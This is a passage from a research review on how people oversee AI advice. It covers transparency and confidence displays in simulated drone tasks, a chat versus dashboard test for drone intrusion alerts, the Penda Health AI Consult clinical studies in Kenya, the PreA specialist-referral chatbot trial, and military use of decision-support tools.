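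In the 2016 experiment, performance and trust rose with each increase in transparency, but workload and response time did not. Performance combines accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones, which the Australian experiments measured separately.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 missions each, with a Recommender that was right 75% of the time. With high transparency, the students accepted correct advice more often but did not reject wrong advice more often. Their sensitivity (d′) improved only because they accepted more correct advice, and their response bias (c) shifted towards accepting. Tatasciore and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled six experiments with this task.

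| Effect of more transparency | Mercado and colleagues | Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | Six pooled experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | Performance rose overall | More often | More often |
| Wrong advice rejected | Performance rose overall | No clear change | No clear change |
| Decision time | No increase | Faster | Faster |
| Reported workload | No increase | Lower | Lower |
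| Trust | Higher | Higher | Higher |

The gains in accuracy can be small. In one of the 2025 experiments, students accepted 88% of right advice with low transparency and 92% with high transparency. If the Recommender is right 80% of the time, that difference adds about three correct decisions per hundred missions. If the high-transparency display also made people miss three more of the Recommender's 20 errors, almost all of the gain would disappear.

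Other results are less favourable. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe, more transparency made people reject fewer wrong recommendations and lowered their d′. From a meta-analysis of ten transparency studies, Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. The six pooled experiments gave a clearer result, but they came from one research group, used one task and tested mostly novices. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, studies with experts in fields such as ship navigation and nuclear plant control have generally found that transparency improves performance. But that improvement could again come mainly from accepting more right advice.

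Operators' failure to catch more errors is a problem for the theory that explanations help when they expose mistakes. The missing rain symbol is visible, like the wall in the maze experiments, but the graph looks normal until the operator compares it with the map, while a route through a wall looks wrong by itself. The graph also supplies the totals, so an operator can make a decision without doing the sums. This may reduce the work of reaching an answer more than the work of checking one.

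An experiment on risk supports this explanation. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023) recorded how often people verified the advice. More transparency led to less verification and didn't make decisions more accurate. People verified more and rejected more of the wrong advice on missions labelled high-risk, where a mistake cost them more of their bonus, as the rule p × d × L > C predicts when L rises.

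High risk also made people slower, and transparency eliminated the delay. Loft and colleagues count the time saved as a benefit, but people may have been using some of that time for the checks that caught errors. The effect of risk is also uncertain, because Tatasciore and colleagues used the same kind of bonus and found no effect on how often people rejected wrong advice.

### Confidence labels

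Half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate.

The labels produced no overall benefit. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, students rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and took longer. Their response bias (c) changed, but their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) did not. The researchers found no sign that the labels were more useful with high transparency. They had hoped for this because a low-confidence label might prompt students to study the bar graph more carefully.

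Showing confidence worked better in an earlier experiment, in which McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots advice about ice forming on an aircraft in flight. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence in its advice were less prone to automation bias. But the low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so always rejecting it was a good strategy, and some pilots reported doing so. With the students' Recommender, rejecting every "somewhat confident" plan would have been correct 40% of the time, while accepting them all would have been correct 60% of the time.

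### Letting operators choose what they see

A designer could hide the extra information behind a button. People who ask for it might read it more carefully, and the others would save time. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. Each student completed 50 missions with low transparency, 50 with high transparency and 50 with a choice between the two.

The students chose high transparency on 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other, although it added no waiting time and little clutter. In the second experiment, 21 students never chose it and 12 always did. Decisions were no more accurate when students had the choice than with either fixed display.

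In the first experiment, the students rated each mission's difficulty before they saw the advice. Missions on which they then asked for more information had an average rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. The risk label made no significant difference. The students therefore tended to ask for reasons when the task looked hard, which is a sensible way to use a language model's advice if hard tasks are also the ones on which the model fails.

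Operators may not ask to see a system's reasoning in the cases where they need it. The trawler case looks easy to the officer because the advice names a familiar rule and an ordinary cargo ship, so the officer probably wouldn't click a "show reasoning" button. A system that can detect its own gaps should show them without waiting for a click.

The experiments do not rule out a better result. Students were still improving when they finished, and in the last third of the second experiment, those with high transparency had a higher d′ than those with low transparency. Someone who used the display every day might learn when to open it. The researchers also could not tell whether the choice helped on the missions where students used it, because those missions were probably harder.

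### How much reasoning is useful

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated area. An agent suggested route changes, some of them wrong, while the participants watched camera feeds for targets. The researchers showed each group a different amount of the agent's reasoning. They counted how often participants accepted a wrong suggestion and treated this as a sign of complacency.

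In one experiment, when participants had information only about their current route, seeing the agent's reasoning reduced complacency. But when the researchers added information that made the situation more ambiguous, complacency increased again, performance fell, and participants' trust matched the agent's reliability less well.

In the other experiment, participants had information about both the current route and the suggested one. The agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Wright and colleagues suggest that giving operators more information about the task may offset some of the harm from confusing reasons.

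The harm therefore came from adding information that people could not easily interpret. On the cargo ship, an example might be "position report received four minutes ago". An officer who knows how quickly such reports go out of date can use it, but another officer may not know whether four minutes is a problem. A language model can easily add such details, since an extra sentence takes very little computation.

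### Time, workload and shared understanding

These results come from people who had one main task and a fixed time to do it. Working teams can face harder conditions.

The experiment in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. The shorter limit made them less accurate and increased their workload. High transparency improved accuracy overall, but it didn't offset the harm from having less time. This only partly supports the National Academies committee's expectation that a status display would be more useful than an explanation under pressure.

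*Workload.* Tatasciore and colleagues report that transparency also failed to offset the harm from a second task that the operator had to do unaided. Larger fleets would worsen this harm. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), which discusses the future of drone computing, argues that one screen per drone becomes unworkable as fleets grow from dozens to thousands. Current interfaces either show the operator too much detail or hide uncertainty until failures spread. If one person supervises 100 drones and each needs a decision every ten minutes, the operator has six seconds per decision, half the shorter limit in the experiment.

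Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe a 2023 experiment in which Gegoff and colleagues told people, before each set of missions, how reliable the Recommender was. High transparency helped people reject wrong advice and made them less likely to reject right advice when the Recommender was less reliable, but it did not make them less likely to accept wrong advice when the Recommender was highly reliable. In that case, people may not have looked at the graph closely enough, a problem Lee and See described in operators who monitor very reliable machines.

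In the Australian task, no vehicle leaves until the operator chooses one, and a late answer counts as wrong. But on a ship that steers itself, a late answer would amount to accepting the plan. *Computing on the Fly* also warns that when a person takes back control in an emergency, there may be a period when neither the person nor the system has a full picture of the situation. Even an accurate explanation could prolong this period if it takes 20 seconds to read.

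*Interdependence.* The Recommender doesn't depend on the operator, and the operator's decision doesn't carry over to the next mission. The convoy is somewhat closer to real teamwork because the agent and the operator jointly determine a route that continues from one decision to the next, but the agent still mostly gives advice and the person mostly judges it. These experiments hardly test other parts of teamwork, such as asking each other questions, dividing the work and correcting misunderstandings.

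An operator may think "deliver to the north entrance if the weather is clear, otherwise wait", but the drone needs numerical settings. The purpose of the instruction is hard to see in those settings, so when the weather changes, the operator may struggle to tell whether the drone is still doing what they wanted. One reason to include a language model in the team is that it could translate instructions into settings and settings back into plain language.

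### A language model as translator

Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, built such a translator for a small drone. The language model turns the operator's command into a formal statement of what must happen and when, such as "reach the roof within 60 seconds and never enter the restricted area". A separate program splits the statement into parts and calculates whether the drone can physically satisfy each one. If any part is impossible, the program rejects the mission, and the language model generates a message to the operator that identifies that part and requests a change.

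The researchers gave three models an impossible mission and also asked each whether the mission was feasible. ChatGPT-4o answered that it was, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 gave no clear answer. The separate program correctly rejected all three models' translations. An explanation based on the program's calculation is better supported than a model's assessment of its own plan. It also identifies the impossible part, so the operator knows what to change.

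Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their program can fail to detect an impossible mission when two of its parts are possible separately but not together. Some of the simplifications it uses are also stricter than the original command, so it could reject a mission that the drone could complete. The program does not check whether the translation matches what the operator meant. If the model translated "north entrance" as the south entrance, the mission could pass the check and the drone would go to the wrong door. The tests covered simulations and a real miniature drone, but they did not measure whether the messages improved operators' decisions.

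### A chat interface for drone security alerts

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, measured people's decisions. Their system monitors a drone's network traffic and movements for signs of a cyberattack. A conventional classifier, not a language model, decides whether an alert is real and what kind of attack it is. The researchers selected 20 of its verdicts, 14 right and 6 wrong, and asked 57 people with experience of AI to audit them. They mixed the confidence scores so that people couldn't use them to find the errors.

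One group saw only the verdict. A second had a dashboard that showed which measurements had influenced the verdict, what would have changed it, and what happened if the user altered a value. The third could ask about the same analyses in a chat with the language model Llama 3.1, which ran them and summarised the results in prose. Comparing the dashboard with the chat is useful because both drew on the same evidence.

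The last two rows of the table are calculated from the agreement and accuracy figures and do not appear in the published results. The calculation assumes that each final decision either upheld or rejected the verdict.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
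| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Right verdicts accepted (calculated) | 76% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (calculated) | 70% | 70% | 80% |

On these figures, the dashboard helped people accept right verdicts without leading them to accept more wrong ones, as in the pooled drone experiments. The chat helped as much with right verdicts but also led people to accept more wrong ones. Chat users were correct 71% of the time, compared with the 70% they would have scored by accepting every verdict. They still rated the chat slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness, trust and understanding.

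Self-reliance fell even with the dashboard, meaning people whose first answer was right gave it up more often when the system was wrong. This is consistent with unchanged acceptance of wrong verdicts if the dashboard also helped other people notice errors they had missed at first.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the verdicts easier to accept and the uncertainty less noticeable. Another possibility is that chat users saw less of the evidence. Dashboard users could open every analysis from a menu, but the chat returned what the user asked for, along with some suggested questions. Someone who asks "Why is this an attack?" gets reasons that support that verdict. Logs of the questions might show whether the people who missed errors had ever asked what could be wrong.

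It is also uncertain whether the chat was worse than the dashboard, because the published tests compare all three groups at once. With 19 people in each group, the gap in self-reliance between the two is only about 1.5 times its standard error. The test statistic for self-reliance, 38, also looks too large for 57 people with the reported averages and spreads. A rough recalculation gives about 10, which would still be significant. For relative AI reliance, the statistic falls from 11 to between 1 and 2, which would not be significant.

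The participants also investigated alerts after the incident, and they qualified for the study through experience with AI, not with flying drones or defending networks. An operator whose drone is under attack would have less time to question the system, but might recognise an implausible reading sooner.

### From bar graphs to paragraphs

The finding from the simulated missions that transfers best to language-model advice is that more information can help people accept right advice without helping them catch wrong advice. This doesn't seem to depend on graphs, since radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step explanations differed in much the same way from those who read its short answers. The effect of confidence labels on the students' readiness to accept advice probably carries over too, because labels like "somewhat confident" are already in words. The tendency to ask for reasons mainly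 when a task looks hard should also carry over.

The savings in time and workload are much less likely to carry over to language-model advice. Students saw the same three bar graphs in the same place for dozens of missions, so they could learn where to look. A language model may put the important fact in a different sentence each time. Reading the 86-word version of the trawler advice would take 23 of the 25 seconds allowed in the easier condition.

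A fixed display also has a place for each fact, so an omission can leave a visible gap. Operators can notice that the rain symbol is missing because they know where it should be. Prose has no set place for each fact, so "The drone is faster, with a travel time of 12 against 15 for the boat" reads as a complete reason and doesn't suggest that rain was relevant. Students often failed to use the gap even when the graph showed it, so people would probably catch fewer omissions in a paragraph.

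The graph was also faithful, in that it showed the numbers the Recommender had used, including the wrong ones. A language model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its recommendation. In the intrusion experiment, the chat at least summarised the output of real analyses, but a model that explains its own recommendation has no comparable record to summarise unless the designer supplies one.

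The simulated missions also gave people feedback after every decision, which operators in the field may not get. Trust rose with transparency in the laboratory, but without that feedback a similar rise in the field could be less justified, particularly if the text is persuasive.

Most of this research varies how much information people see, not what kind. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) examines types of explanation instead. The drone task would suit a direct comparison of formats. Researchers could keep the Recommender and its errors but replace the bar graph, giving one group a paragraph and another a short list of the same facts with a fixed line for weather. If the list group noticed more often that the Recommender had missed rain, the layout would be responsible, since both groups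 would have the same information.

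## Systems in routine use

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, added a language model to its patient record system in February 2024. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and can diagnose and prescribe without a physician. Researchers have studied the tool, AI Consult, in three ways: a review of past records, a comparison of error rates, and a randomised trial that followed patients for two weeks. These clinicians were treating real patients and faced only the model's own mistakes, unlike the doctors in trials with planted errors.

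### From a button to a traffic light

In the first version, a clinician clicked a button during a visit and chose a kind of feedback. The system sent the notes, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o and showed the reply in a text box. The longest option produced several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, treatment, missing tests and gaps in the history.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025. It has no button and works in four steps:

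1. The clinician fills in one of five parts of the record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and moves on to another.
2. This sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, with a summary of local guidelines and examples of problems that deserve each colour.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. The clinician responds to the colour. If they change the entry, the model checks it again.

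| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell | Nothing, though they can open the message |
| Red | Safety-critical concern | A pop-up window | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

A clinician who acknowledges a red alert can still leave the decision as it is. Yellow alerts can also change a clinician's assessment. In *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

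Penda reached this design by trial and error. It first considered checking the record only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse. An early version showed only red alerts, which left no way to raise moderate concerns without interrupting. It also had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Red alerts about missing details in the patient's history appeared too often, so Penda made the threshold for them more lenient. Penda chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because advice that arrived late was of little use.

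The design resembles cognitive forcing because clinicians write down their own diagnosis before the model comments on it. But the model receives only what they have typed. If a clinician prescribes amoxicillin, the system has a good chance of showing red when the notes mention a reaction to penicillin, but it may show green when nobody asked about allergies.

### Harmful advice in the 2024 records

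*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied the first version. A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had requested the longest form of feedback. For each visit, the panel compared the notes written before the advice, the advice and the final notes.

In 917 visits (62%), clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice. Often there was nothing important to change, but in 362 of these visits the model had given helpful advice about a risk in the notes.

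The panel judged the advice harmful in 115 visits, most often because it recommended the wrong medication or omitted an important possible diagnosis. The harmful advice appeared in the final record in 67 of those visits (58%), fully in 25 and partly in 42. The margin of sampling error for that percentage is about 9 percentage points. Follow-up found no patients harmed by this advice.

The panel also found safety concerns in 547 of the original notes. The model's advice led clinicians to remove the risk completely in 67 visits and partly in 51, or 118 in total. According to the abstract, the risk was fully mitigated in all 118, which contradicts the detailed results. Agweyu and colleagues compare this 22% rate with the 58% and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

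The comparison is weaker than it looks, because harmful advice could appear in the final record without influencing anyone. The researchers re-examined the cases rated as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already entered. A clinician who then did nothing would count as having adopted harmful advice, whereas doing nothing about helpful advice counted as ignoring it.

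Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of the 115 harmful responses endorsed the existing plan and that all 40 plans stayed in place. Clinicians would then have adopted 27 of the other 75 harmful recommendations, or 36%. The real number of endorsements could be higher or lower. The 58% therefore shows that clinicians often failed to correct a plan when the model's advice about it was wrong, but not how often the advice caused the error.

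The definition of harm is also uncertain. The panel rated 1,455 of the 1,469 responses as at least mostly in line with local guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses also received that rating. One reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns, and most records had only one reviewer. Some mistakes were clear, however, such as when the model expanded "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

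### Fewer errors with the second version

Korom and colleagues studied the redesigned tool in nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave access to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random. For the others, the model ran in "shadow mode", recording alerts without displaying them. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

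In the main study period, from March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Based on the published figures, the share of visits rated as having a diagnostic error fell from roughly 35% to 29% with the tool, and the share rated as having a treatment error fell from 57% to 49%.

The physicians rated only the notes from each visit, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, but the physicians couldn't tell from a note whether a clinician never asked a question or asked it and didn't write down the answer. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes and spent longer on each patient, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for those without it.

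OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. All but one of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much these interests could have affected the results, but an independent test is still needed.

### Getting clinicians to respond to red

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, which it called the "left in red" rate. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were resolving hardly more problems than those who couldn't. Penda then made the system faster and began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Respected clinicians at each clinic coached the others, and managers told clinicians their own rates and how they compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with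 the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

Treatment errors fell by 13% in this period, compared with a statistically insignificant 4% in the first month. Korom and colleagues attribute the larger reduction to active deployment, but the uncertainty intervals for the two periods overlap. By then, clinicians also had more practice and faster software with better-adjusted alerts.

The share of visits in which at least one part of the record started with a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, but stayed between 45% and 50% without it. This suggests that clinicians learned to avoid some mistakes before the model flagged them. They may also have learned which details to type to avoid an alert.

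The "left in red" rate measures compliance, which is only part of oversight. The rate rises equally whether a clinician correctly rejects a false alarm or ignores a real danger. This problem is smaller if the colours closely match real errors, and Korom and colleagues checked that match against the physicians' ratings.

| Part of the visit | Error rate when the last colour was red | Yellow | Green |
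|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours give useful information about history, diagnosis and treatment, but none about tests. The physicians found an error in a third of the treatment plans that ended in green, and no meaningful error in more than half of the diagnoses that ended in red. Pairs of physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, so the true differences between the colours may be larger than the measured ones. Still, a manager who tried to bring the "left in red" rate close to zero would probably pressure clinicians into accepting some bad advice.

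Clinicians also have to see the alerts. In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them, because the pop-ups were not yet reliably visible.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether the second version helped patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it from April to July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the research.

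The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher (p = 0.13).

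The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, which is possible because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could mislead readers because the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

Six Kenyan family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, their treatment plan and the completeness of their notes. These ratings are the trial's best evidence of better decisions, but the system let clinicians copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record, so the physicians may have been rating some text written by GPT-4o.

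### How clinicians handled red alerts

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged both the advice and the clinician's response. The following table groups the counts from the trial's flow chart.

| Physicians' view of the advice | Alerts | Clinician followed it fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 | 532 | 206 |
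| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Comparing how often clinicians followed sound and unsafe alerts comes close to measuring oversight quality in routine care. They at least partly followed 78% of the sound alerts and 60% of the unsafe ones. If partial adherence counts as acceptance, the sensitivity index d′ is about 0.5, so clinicians could tell sound alerts from unsafe ones to some extent. But they fully followed both kinds about equally often (20% of sound alerts and 21% of unsafe ones).

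The 60% is close to the 58% from the 2024 records, and it is better evidence that advice influenced people, because a red alert flags a possible problem in what the clinician has written, and following it normally means changing the plan. However, the 60% comes from only 42 alerts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%.

Underreliance was more common than overreliance in absolute numbers. Clinicians completely ignored 206 sound alerts and at least partly followed 25 unsafe ones. The physicians considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified, and 487 of those involved partial adherence. They seem to have faulted clinicians mainly for following sound alerts only in part.

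The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often clinicians relied on a green tick that was wrong.

### How all three results can be true

Of the three studies, the first measured what clinicians did with individual pieces of advice, the second measured errors in their notes, and the third, a trial, measured what happened to patients. A tool that rarely gives bad advice can reduce errors overall even if people accept most of the bad advice. In the 2024 records, harmful advice reached the final notes in 4.6% of visits, while clinicians reduced an existing risk in 8.0%.

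Fewer errors in the notes may also make little difference to patients over two weeks. Many conditions in primary care get better without treatment, as Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Even if every treatment failure came from a treatment error, a 13% reduction in those errors would prevent two to three failures per 1,000 patients. The trial had enough patients to reliably detect a drop of ten per 1,000, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, another co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

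The trial's researchers also added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had promoted it heavily in the months before the trial. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network of clinics, so some clinicians in its comparison group had probably used AI Consult shortly before. If the tool had taught them to avoid mistakes, the two groups' results would have been more similar.

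None of the three studies isolates the effect of the colours. When Penda added them in the second version, it also changed the trigger, the prompt, the length of the advice and whether clinicians had to acknowledge it. Both later studies compared clinicians who received coloured advice with clinicians who received no advice. The benefit could come from the colours, from GPT-4o's medical knowledge or from a reminder to look again.

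A fairer test of presentation would give every clinician the same advice at the same moment and vary only how it appears. One group could see the coloured alerts and another the same sentences in plain text, with both groups following the same rule about acknowledging them. Researchers could then compare how often each group accepted sound advice and how often it accepted unsafe advice, as the physicians did for the red alerts.

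### A report that doctors could not copy

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA at two Chinese hospitals. PreA interviews patients by phone app before they see a specialist, then writes a report with the patient's history, suggested tests and up to three possible diagnoses. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go without it. The researchers had the 111 specialists read the report on the patient's phone to stop them copying it into their notes.

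Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes when patients had used PreA alone, compared with 4.4 minutes without it. Tao and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot had influenced what doctors wrote. They tried to classify notes by whether the doctor had seen a PreA report, and did little better than chance (p = 0.81). They also found no significant differences in the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They call these results "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt the model's content.

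The result is good evidence against wholesale copying, which the trial's design made difficult anyway, but much weaker evidence about automation bias. A doctor can adopt a diagnosis in a few words of their own, and a test for a general difference in the notes could easily miss a small number of wrong diagnoses. Where PreA's diagnosis could be compared with a doctor's, the two agreed in more than 90% of cases, but this could be because PreA influenced the doctor or because both were correct. The trial doesn't report how often specialists followed PreA when it was wrong.

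If the reports did not change doctors' decisions, they did not improve them either. Doctors spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report, which may have been enough to spare them some questions but not to reconsider a diagnosis. AI Consult, by contrast, let clinicians copy text and produced better-rated notes, but it risked carrying the model's mistakes into the record.

PreA gives the doctor a possible diagnosis before they speak to the patient, while AI Consult responds only after the clinician has written something. Research on cognitive forcing suggests that PreA's order is more likely to anchor the doctor on the model's answer. PreA partly guards against this by generating evidence for and against each diagnosis, but the trial did not test that feature separately.

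### Language models on military staffs

Much less is public about how military staffs respond to such advice. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that commanders want decision support because, at the operational level of war, they have to combine a great deal of information quickly and make life-and-death decisions. The report covers AI systems in general, not only language models.

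Some armed forces already use language models for this work. CSET's *Phase two of military AI has arrived* (2025), a notice about an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that the US military was increasingly using chatbot-style tools for intelligence analysis and decision support during deployments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* describes an expansion from battlefield to strategic decisions. Models now help senior officials plan for scenarios, develop courses of action and run war games. The Council's article warns that militaries that expect too much from the technology can become overconfident.

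The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons with full or partial autonomy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander. They argue that such software already shapes lethal decisions and can introduce errors and bias into them. Ranked lists deserve particular attention because radiologists often gave the first diagnosis on GPT-4's list even when that diagnosis was wrong.

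CSET recommends that military units share performance data with specialists who can test whether continued use is responsible. It also recommends appointing a responsible AI officer in each unit to promote knowledge of AI and to record system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report accidents. These records would help units avoid repeating errors, but units could not use them to measure the rate of overreliance, because unnoticed errors go unreported and incident files do not record how often staff accepted or rejected sound advice.

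It is unclear whether any armed force has published a measure of how well its staff oversee these tools. This would require something like the Kenyan review of red alerts, in which independent experts judge a sample of recommendations and what the staff did with each one. Secrecy would make the results difficult to publish, and in war the correct decision may still be unknown long afterwards. It would be easier to start with exercises, because the organisers know the true situation and can record whether officers had access to the evidence against a wrong recommendation. Simulated vehicle missions have the same advantage, but a staff exercise would also include the written summaries, discussion and rank that shape real decisions.
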